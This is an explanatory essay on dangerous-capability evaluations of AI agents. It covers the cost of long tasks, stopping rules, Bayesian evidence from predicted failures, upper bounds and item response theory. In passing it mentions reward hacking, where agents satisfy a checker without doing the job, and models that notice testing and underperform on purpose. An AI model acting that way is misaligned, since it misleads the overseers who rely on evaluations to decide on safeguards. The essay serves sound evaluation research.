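# Stopping rules and the evidential value of running tasks an AI model is expected to fail

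## Why evaluators leave tasks out

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, edit files, probe a network, and work for hours without a person's help. Evaluators measure what agents can do by setting them tasks and counting the successes. The results are used in public rankings of models and help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards.

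The hardest tasks in these tests are mostly the longest, and therefore the most expensive to run. They are also the tasks an evaluator most expects the model to fail. Spending a thousand dollars on an expected failure looks wasteful, so evaluators are tempted to skip these tasks or stop them early. This is sound for some uses of the results, but it can remove most of the evidence for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

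A predicted failure is a task that the evaluator, before running it, expects the model to fail. A skipped task is one in the collection that the evaluator did not run on the model being tested. A stopping rule determines when to end testing, given the results so far.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Every evaluation of this kind starts from a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks, each with an automatic or human check of success. The research organisation Epoch AI built one such suite, *MirrorCode*, with METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models. In *MirrorCode*, the model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original and read the documentation, but it cannot see the source code or reach the internet.

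The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI uses a simple one, with a command line, a text editor and a tool that checks the new code against some of the tests. Other scaffolds are more elaborate, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Choosing a scaffold is therefore part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small "dev set" of tasks before they touch the main suite.

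An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, and it ends in success, failure or a cut-off. The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators make several attempts per task. In MirrorCode, an attempt succeeds only if the rebuilt program gives exactly the original's output on every test, including tests the model never saw. The best attempts at one program, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considers that near-perfect, but it does not count as a solve under this rule.

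METR's staff launch six attempts on each task, about 1,000 in all, which implies a suite of some 170 tasks. In theory the attempts take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must review the attempts that look like reward hacks, where the agent satisfied the checker without doing the job. They must also check whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text in which developers measure a model's work.

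Those figures describe Time Horizon 1.1, a task suite METR has since moved on from. (A time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which the evaluator predicts a model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.) METR had already warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer, and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The six attempts and two weeks are therefore best read as what the older suite of shorter tasks required.

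### What long tasks cost

Short agent tasks are cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 an attempt. Long tasks cost much more, though their prices vary widely. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 needed only 14 hours and $251 for Gotree, which Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks, but that is still more than a hundred times the average cost of an attempt on the leaderboard.

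Whole evaluations have become expensive too. According to R&D World, one standard run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, cost $26,098. One pass through PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Attempting each task eight times instead of once would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

Harder tasks cost more to run because agents need more tokens to complete them. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the tokens agents needed with the time skilled humans needed on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. The pattern holds even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests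 that the task itself determines the minimum number needed. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and the data cover only two domains. Failure may also add to the cost, since an agent that is making no progress can keep going until it hits its limit.

### Four kinds of omission

"Leaving tasks out" covers several different practices, and they do different damage.

The simplest way to leave a task out is never to start it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. Evaluators can omit easy tasks as well as hard ones. Epoch AI's own leaderboard, for example, leaves out the smallest MirrorCode programs.

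An evaluator can also stop repeating a task early. Someone who planned six attempts and saw the first two fail may decide that the other four are not worth the money. The task then appears in the results, but with less evidence than tasks that were run the full six times. Many evaluators never plan repeats, and most of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard record a single attempt per task.

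A token or time limit leaves tasks out less visibly, because evaluators usually record a cut-off attempt as a failure. Limits affect the longest tasks first. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model it tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's time horizon at 80% success rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Many software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 a task. Even the MirrorCode leaderboard's generous limits of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt would have ruled out the 19-day attempt.

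METR has responded by raising the limit until the success rate stops improving. It wants to measure the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, as the philosopher Toby Ord learned when he asked for its cost data. But in a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) concedes that this measure is not well defined if the score never levels off.

Finally, an evaluator may not test a model at all. METR says it has limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. Its list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR also publishes only estimates it is confident in, so a missing estimate could mean that nobody ran the test or that the test gave no usable result.

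### Ranking, scoring and showing absence

How much any of this matters depends on what the results are for.

A task that every model fails adds zero to every total, so removing it cannot change how the models rank. On eight agent benchmarks, Ndzomga found that running only tasks of middling difficulty cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and produced rankings that had a mean correlation of 0.94 with the full ones (1 would be a perfect match). Running only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of 0.64. This evidence suggests that evaluators who only want to rank models are better off leaving out tasks they expect the models to fail, at least until a much stronger model arrives. Ndzomga advises a full run at that point, because a large jump in capability can make the old selection of tasks obsolete.

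Estimating agents' scores is harder than ranking them, because it requires filling in each missing result. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of these estimates with R², the share of the variation in full scores that a prediction accounts for. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when the held-out agent resembled the others. It fell to 0.65 for agents on an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 0.54 when the method had to predict a random fifth of the agents at once. The rankings remained reliable in all three cases, so a shortened test can put two agents in the right order even when its estimates of their scores are well off.

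A claim that an AI system lacks a capability is about the hard tasks, and results on easy tasks support it only through a statistical model of how success falls with difficulty. Ndzomga calls the shortened protocol inappropriate where "absolute capability claims are needed". An evaluator who wants to make such a claim has reason to leave out the easy tasks instead. In June METR (2026) did so with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, running only 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish the bound, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. In its later evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its main finding on one demanding task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with information from Anthropic.

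Most research on cheaper testing serves the other two purposes. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and gave the field a common definition. Write $\hat\theta_{\text{full}}$ for the result of the full evaluation, $\hat\theta_{\text{comp}}$ for the estimate from the shortened one, and $C$ for cost. The goal is

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{comp}}, \hat\theta_{\text{full}}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{while} \quad C_{\text{comp}} < C_{\text{full}},$$

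where $L$ measures the difference in score or in ranking and $\varepsilon$ is the error the evaluator will tolerate. A method can meet this standard and still miss a rare, dangerous success, since one success hardly moves a total.

### An example suite

The numbers in the rest of the discussion come from an invented suite of 40 tasks, divided into four bands of ten. Its figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, though $1,000 for a very long task lies between the two MirrorCode costs above.

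| Band | Human time | Predicted success | Cost of one attempt | Cost of one pass | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 15 minutes | 97% | $2 | $20 | 9.7 |
| B | up to 2 hours | 70% | $20 | $200 | 7.0 |
| C | up to 16 hours | 15% | $150 | $1,500 | 1.5 |
| D | longer than 16 hours | 2% | $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 |
| All 40 | | 46% | | $11,720 | 18.4 |

One pass, meaning one attempt at every task, costs $11,720. Band D accounts for $10,000 of that, or 85%, and is expected to produce 0.2 successes. Six attempts per task, as in METR's procedure, would cost $70,320.

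The evaluator is concerned with band D. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 10% there would need further safeguards. The true rate is the average the evaluator would see across the ten tasks after a very large number of attempts, with good elicitation and an ample budget. A model could average 10% by having a one-in-ten chance on every task, or by always solving one task and never solving the other nine. Real results tend to be a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

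If the evaluator skips band D and enters ten zeros, the bill drops to $1,720 and the expected score drops from 46% to 45.5%. The model still ranks above a weaker one that also fails nearly everything in band D. But if the prediction is wrong and the true success rate on band D is 10%, the expected score on the full suite is 48%, only two points above the predicted 46%. That small difference in the total separates a model of no concern from one that needs further safeguards. tinyBenchmarks, a well-known method for shortening question-and-answer tests, reproduces full scores to within about 2%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

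Capping every attempt at $200 would also be cheap, at $3,720 a pass. Bands A to C would run as before, and each attempt in band D would stop after a fifth of its budget. The published table would probably show ten attempts and ten failures in band D. That would look like much better evidence than ten blanks, even though no attempt had the budget to finish.

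## How much a predicted failure tells

Skipping band D of the example suite saves $10,000 and gives up ten attempts that would probably all fail. The evidential value of those attempts depends on how much their results could change the evaluator's beliefs about the model. The evaluator can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### One failure, one success

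Take two hypotheses about the model. Either its true success rate on tasks like those in band D is 2%, as the evaluator predicted, or it is 10%, the rate that would call for further safeguards. The real rate could be anything, but two values keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds. Bayes' rule is then

$$\frac{P(\text{2\%}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{10\%}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{2\%})}{P(\text{10\%})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{2\%})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{10\%})}$$

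The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is under one hypothesis as under the other. A failure has a probability of 98% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. One failure moves the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 52%. A success is five times as probable at the higher rate, so it moves the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 17%, and it takes 19 failures to cancel that change.

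An expected failure must change the evaluator's belief less than an unexpected success would. Before the attempt, the evaluator gives success a probability of 6%, the average of 2% and 10%. A coherent evaluator cannot expect the result, on average, to shift their belief in a particular direction, so the 94% chance of a small shift after a failure has to balance the 6% chance of a large opposite shift after a success.

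Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used likelihood ratios to break German ciphers and measured them on a logarithmic scale. Good recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that Turing's unit was the deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, which they took to be roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. One failure on band D provides about a third of a deciban of evidence, and one success provides seven.

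A predicted failure can still be strong evidence. Failures on band D are weak evidence because even the model of concern would fail nine times in ten. But if a dangerous model would solve a task 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, a single failure would raise an evaluator's confidence that the model is harmless from 50% to 90%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a benchmark of fixed prompts, used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate, would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as one such failure.

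The evaluator therefore needs to know how often a capable model would succeed under the same test conditions. The $200 cap on band D, for example, made failure certain at either success rate, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and ten capped failures leave the evaluator's estimate at 50%. Kaur recommends measuring a capable model's success rate with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur adds, but almost never report how often the test procedure detects them.

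### Ten failures

When results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten failures have a ratio of (0.98/0.90)<sup>10</sup>, or 2.34, in favor of the lower rate. They cost $10,000 and reduce the probability of the worrying hypothesis from 50% to 30%.

One success in ten attempts would favour the higher rate by 2.32 to 1, almost exactly as strongly as ten failures would favour the lower rate. The nine failures cancel about half the evidence from the success. With more than ten attempts, no successes is stronger evidence than one success. At 20 attempts, one success is no evidence either way, because a model with a 10% success rate would be expected to succeed about twice. Kaur finds the same reversal in benchmarks of harmful prompts. When comparing a 1% harm rate with a 0.5% rate over 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding a single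 one.

All of this concerns how often a model succeeds, not whether it can do the task at all. One genuine success proves that it can, but no number of failures proves that it can't. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore models such tests as a source of lower bounds on what AI systems can do.

An evaluator may prefer not to pick two hypotheses, and can instead ask for an upper bound, the highest success rate that the results leave plausible at a stated confidence. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

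$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

At any higher rate, the model would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients.

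Ten failures without a success put an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate, more than twice the 10% that would require safeguards. To exclude a rate of 10%, the evaluator needs 29 failures without a success, which cost $29,000. A model that succeeds at the predicted rate of 2% has only a 56% chance of failing all 29 attempts. To allow for one success, the evaluator has to plan for 46 attempts from the start. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take 149 failures without a success.

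The required sample grows quickly as the rate of concern falls. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three also gives 300 for a rate of 1%. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold between a rate of one in 10,000 and half that rate takes 46,049 clean results. That may be feasible with short prompts, but at $1,000 an attempt it would cost $46 million.

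### What the upper bound leaves out

The 26% upper bound can look inconsistent with the 70% confidence that the rate is only 2% because the bound ignores everything the evaluator believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior beliefs can change such a bound. In their main example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they start by assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the equivalent bound is 0.11%.

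Assuming no prior information still requires choosing a prior. Statisticians have several standard priors for this case, and after ten failures they put the upper bound on the success rate anywhere from just above zero to 24%.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Using the rule of three's upper bound on the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own estimate of the rate, based on all the available information, gives a 5.3% chance, so the "cautious" figure made a dangerous condition look less likely. For the same reason, an evaluator deciding about safeguards should use the whole range of plausible success rates, with their probabilities, and not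 the 26% alone.

The bound also depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Each attempt needs good elicitation and enough budget to succeed, and the checker has to recognise success. If two of the ten tasks are broken and impossible to pass, failures on them provide no evidence, and ten failures raise the probability of the lower rate to 66% instead of 70%. A model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms makes failures even weaker evidence, and a positive control that behaves honestly will not reveal the problem. The formula also requires the number of attempts to be fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops at a convenient moment needs a different method.

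Finally, the attempts have to be independent, and the tasks have to be a fair sample of whatever the evaluator wants to make a claim about. Repeated attempts make these conditions harder to meet.

### Repeats and new tasks

Band D has only ten tasks, so an evaluator who wants 29 attempts must either repeat some or find more. If only those ten tasks mattered, repeating them would be enough. If the model failed all ten three times each, that would rule out an average success rate of 10% on them, however much its chance of success varied from task to task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the general point that when an evaluator cares about one specific set of questions, the only noise to worry about is the model's inconsistency.

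A claim about a dangerous capability usually covers more than the ten tasks tested. They represent a large class of long tasks, most of which nobody has written. The evaluator may have happened to choose ten that the model can't do, and repeating those ten doesn't correct for that.

Repeating a task adds less information when attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Suppose a model always solves a tenth of long tasks and never solves the rest. After one failure on a task, every further attempt will fail, so six attempts give no more information than one. If the model instead has a one-in-ten chance of solving each long task on every attempt, a repeat gives as much information as an attempt at a new task.

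METR's results for GPT-5 lie in between. The tasks near its time horizon split about evenly into those it always solved, never solved and solved inconsistently. The intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 when every task has the same chance of being solved and 1 when each task always gives the same result. If GPT-5 solved each of the inconsistent tasks half the time, the correlation would be 0.67.

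*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation directly by running models up to 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. It was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where the model succeeded only 6.6% of the time. That low value is probably a better guide to band D than one measured on tasks GPT-5 solves half the time, though it rests on 26 questions.

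Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for correlated results, which lets the chance of success vary from task to task. Applied to six failed passes through band D, or 60 failures for $60,000, it gives these upper bounds:

| Correlation between attempts at the same task | Upper bound after 60 failures on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (every attempt independent) | 4.9% |
| 0.30 (GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions) | 8.7% |
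| 0.67 (GPT-5 near its time horizon) | 15% |
| 1 (every repeat gives the same result) | 26% |

One attempt at each of 29 different tasks would give a bound of 9.8% at less than half the cost, not counting the cost of writing 19 new tasks. An evaluator who treated the 60 attempts as independent would report 4.9%, which could be too low by a factor of three.

The same reasoning applies to average scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each one:

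$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $K$ the number of attempts at each, $x$ the model's average score on a question, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score on question $i$ from one attempt to the next. Raising $K$ shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from $\sigma_i^2$. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, six attempts per question cut the variance by five-ninths compared with a single attempt, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an evaluator with a fixed total number of attempts should spread them over as many tasks as possible. In one example, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times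 each.

Comparing two models is different because a hard question is usually hard for both, so much of the variation between questions cancels when the evaluator compares their results question by question. Wang finds that most of the remaining variation comes from each model's inconsistency across attempts at the same question, which averaging over repeats does reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this lowers the smallest difference an evaluator can detect from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. This is a good reason to repeat tasks when ranking models, but it does not help support a claim that a capability is absent.

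Repeated attempts also help distinguish a task the model sometimes solves from one it never solves. Suppose a task near the model's time horizon is equally likely to be one it always solves, solves half the time, or never solves. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 50% at the start to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so an evaluator who stops after two failures loses fairly little information. On band D, though, the model may solve a task it "sometimes" solves in only one attempt in ten. Six straight failures are then only 1.9 times as probable on a task it never solves as on one it sometimes solves, so they distinguish the two only weakly.

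### When a test is worth its cost

Whether weak evidence is worth $10,000 depends on how it will be used. In 1967 Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) reports in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

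The proof compares two ways of choosing. Write $a$ for an action, $h$ for a hypothesis, $e$ for a possible test result, and $u(a,h)$ for the value of taking action $a$ when $h$ is true. Someone who skips the test has to pick one action to cover every result the test might have given:

$$V_{\text{skip}}=\max_a\sum_e\sum_h P(h)\,P(e\mid h)\,u(a,h)$$

Someone who runs it can pick the best action for each result:

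$$V_{\text{test}}=\sum_e\max_a\sum_h P(h)\,P(e\mid h)\,u(a,h)$$

$V_{\text{test}}$ cannot be smaller, because whoever runs the test can choose the same action every time. The two are equal when one action is best whatever the result.

The theorem covers only free evidence, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is free only if gathering it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Otherwise, the evaluator should run the test only if $V_{\text{test}}-V_{\text{skip}}$ exceeds the value of what they give up to run it. If no possible result would change the decision, that difference is zero, so the evaluator should skip the test.

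Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states two further assumptions. The first is that the test must not disturb what it measures. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. The second is that the decision-maker must expect to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then act on them, so a developer gains nothing from running band D if it will release its model whatever the result.

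To apply the rule to band D, suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold, with a true rate of 10%, and a 95% chance that its rate is 2%. Ten failures would lower the 5% to 2.2%. One success in ten would raise it to 10.9%, two to 40%, and three to 78%. Suppose also that unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 million. The value of the ten attempts then depends on how much harm would follow from leaving out safeguards that the model needed:

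| Cost of missing safeguards | Add safeguards if the probability exceeds | Results that would change the decision | Expected gain from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | three or more successes | $2,700 |
| $9 million | 10% | one or more successes | $119,000 |
| $99 million | 1% | none | $0 |

When the potential loss is $9 million, the test is worth far more than its $10,000 cost. Without it, the evaluator would leave out the safeguards and accept an expected loss of $450,000, which is 5% of $9 million. With it, the expected loss falls to about $331,000, including the cost of unnecessary safeguards when a model with a 2% success rate succeeds by chance. About $103,000 of the gain comes from results with two or more successes, which have a combined probability of only 3%. The test is therefore worth running even though the evaluator will most likely see ten failures and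 leave out the safeguards as planned.

At $1 million, three successes would change the decision, but they are so improbable that the expected gain doesn't cover the cost.

At $99 million, where the stakes are highest, the ten attempts are worth nothing because the evaluator would already add safeguards at a probability of 5%, and ten failures would not bring it below 1%. Twenty failures would bring it below 1%, and attempts at 20 different tasks would cost $20,000 and have an expected gain of about $32,000. An evaluator who considers ten attempts at a time would wrongly conclude that further testing is pointless, so the rule has to cover the whole plan.

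### Taking the prediction as given

The main difficulty is that all these figures depend on the evaluator's own forecasts, including the 2% success rate and the 5% chance that the model is above the threshold. If a more confident evaluator put that chance at 0.1%, then with $9 million at stake it would take four successes in ten to justify safeguards, and the expected gain from running band D would drop from $119,000 to less than $100. The right decision would change from running the tasks to skipping them, even though the tasks, the model and the stakes are the same.

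Good's theorem doesn't determine who is right, because it concerns what decision-makers expect based on their own probabilities. Good later showed that gathering evidence need not be worthwhile in expectation when judged by someone else's probabilities. A developer who puts the probability at 0.1% and a regulator who puts it at 5% can therefore both apply the rule correctly and disagree about whether to run the tests. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not generally hold for people with imprecise beliefs, so an evaluator who gives only a range from 0.1% to 5% loses its guarantee.

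Evaluators can measure how often a model succeeds at tasks it was predicted to fail only by running some of those tasks. An evaluator who is certain that the model will fail will always conclude that the test isn't worth running, and so will never collect the results that could prove the prediction wrong.

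## Estimating ability and difficulty with item response theory

When an evaluator has never run the band D tasks on the model, a prediction like the 2% for that band usually comes from a curve that describes how success falls as tasks get harder. The evaluator uses the model's results on easier tasks to estimate where the fall begins, then uses the curve to predict results on harder ones. Item response theory is the family of statistical models behind such curves. Psychologists developed it for educational tests, where it lets examiners compare students who answered different questions. It can also compare AI models that evaluators ran on different tasks, which makes it attractive to evaluators who want to skip some tasks.

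### Ability, difficulty and slope

The simplest version gives each AI model one number, its ability $\theta$, and each task one number, its difficulty $b$. Both sit on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and falls to just under 2% when ability is four units below. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, or the Rasch model.

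The two-parameter model adds a slope $a$ for each task:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

On a task with a steep slope, models slightly below the required ability nearly always fail and models slightly above it nearly always succeed. A task whose outcome depends mostly on luck has a shallow slope. At a slope of zero, every model has the same chance of success, so the result gives no information about ability.

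To fit either version, the analyst looks for the numbers that make the observed results as probable as possible. Write $y_i=1$ if attempt $i$ succeeded and $0$ if it failed. The logarithm of the probability of all the results together, known as the log-likelihood, is

$$\log L=\sum_i\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

If the analyst knows the difficulties and slopes, only ability has to be estimated. The derivative of $\log L$ with respect to ability is $\sum_i a_i(y_i-p_i)$, and the best estimate is the ability at which this equals zero. When all slopes are equal, the expected number of successes at that ability matches the actual number. In the example suite, the model's predicted ability is set at zero, which corresponds to 18.4 expected successes. If the model solves 20 of the 40 tasks, the ability estimate rises to 0.41, and the predicted success rate on band D rises from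 2% to 3%.

If the difficulties are also unknown, the analyst estimates them together with the abilities, using a table of many AI models' results on many tasks. Adding one to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, as well as a unit.

### How much one attempt sharpens the estimate

Each attempt contributes $a(y-p)$ to the derivative above, and this contribution pulls the ability estimate up or down. With a slope of 1, a failure on band D pulls by −0.02 and a success by +0.98. If the prediction is right, the pulls average out to zero over many attempts. Fisher information, which measures how much one attempt is expected to sharpen the estimate of ability, is the variance of this pull:

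$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[a^2(y-p)^2\right]=a^2p(1-p)$$

The last step holds because a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. Information adds up over independent attempts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. The example suite, with a slope of 1 throughout, gives these values:

| Band | Difficulty relative to the model's ability | Predicted success | Information per attempt | Attempts needed to match one 50% task |
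|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.5 | 97% | 0.029 | 8.6 |
| B | −0.8 | 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.7 | 15% | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| D | 3.9 | 2% | 0.020 | 12.8 |

A task the model has an even chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, about as much as 13 tasks from band D. One pass through the whole suite provides 3.86 units. Band D supplies 5% of that information and accounts for 85% of the cost, while band A is almost as uninformative but costs only $20. Skipping band D raises the standard error of the ability estimate from 0.51 to 0.52. Evaluators who want only that estimate have no good reason to spend $10,000 on such a small improvement, and methods that choose tasks by how much information they provide will rarely pick band D.

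These values also depend on the evaluator's forecast. If the model's true success rate on band D were 10%, each attempt there would provide 0.09 units of information, more than four times the forecast value.

### What the curve implies about band D

Suppose the evaluator skips band D and the model scores as predicted on the other three bands. With a standard error of 0.52, the 95% upper bound on its ability is 0.86 above the estimate, and a model with that ability would solve 4.6% of band D. The curve gives this bound for $1,720, whereas ten actual failures on band D cost $10,000 and gave a much looser upper bound of 26%.

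This extra precision comes from assuming that one ability and one slope apply to all four bands. If so, a model that solves 10% of band D must be 1.7 units more able than predicted, so it would also solve 49% of band C instead of 15%. That would make band C a good test for the dangerous model. Ten attempts there would cost $1,500, and two successes in those ten would favour the harmless hypothesis by 5.6 to 1, while ten failures on band D favour it by 2.3 to 1.

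But the evaluator may be worried about a model that solves 15% of band C, as predicted, and still solves 10% of band D, perhaps because it is unusually good at keeping track of long projects. Such a model does not follow the assumed curve, and no number of attempts on bands A to C would reveal this. Whether easier tasks can replace band D therefore depends on how well real agents follow the curve. Evaluators have studied this most closely for METR's time horizon.

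### Human time as the measure of difficulty

The time horizon is a close relative of the models above. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with the formula

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}(\log h_{\text{agent}}-\log t_{\text{task}})\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes humans, usually the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The logarithm of $h$ takes the place of ability and the logarithm of $t$ the place of difficulty. The slope $\beta$ belongs to the agent instead of the task. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from the same curve:

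$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and about a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

Using human time fixes the task difficulties in advance, so METR can fit each AI model separately from its own results and predict success on a task no model has tried. However, the formula assigns the same difficulty to all tasks of the same length.

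Time Horizon 1.1 has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. In the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR computes a confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, drawing families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refitting the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that held 95% of the results.

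Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizon estimates are strongly correlated between AI models. If the suite's tasks at some length happen to be easy, every model's estimated horizon comes out too long. They were therefore more confident in the trend, a doubling every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, than in any one model's horizon. The trend is enough for tracking progress, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute horizon of a single model.

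### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses.

In March 2026, METR examined how much its choices of method also affected the estimate. The figure below for one shared slope is calculated from METR's noise-corrected result.

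| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Give all AI models the same slope | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for noise and use only private tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

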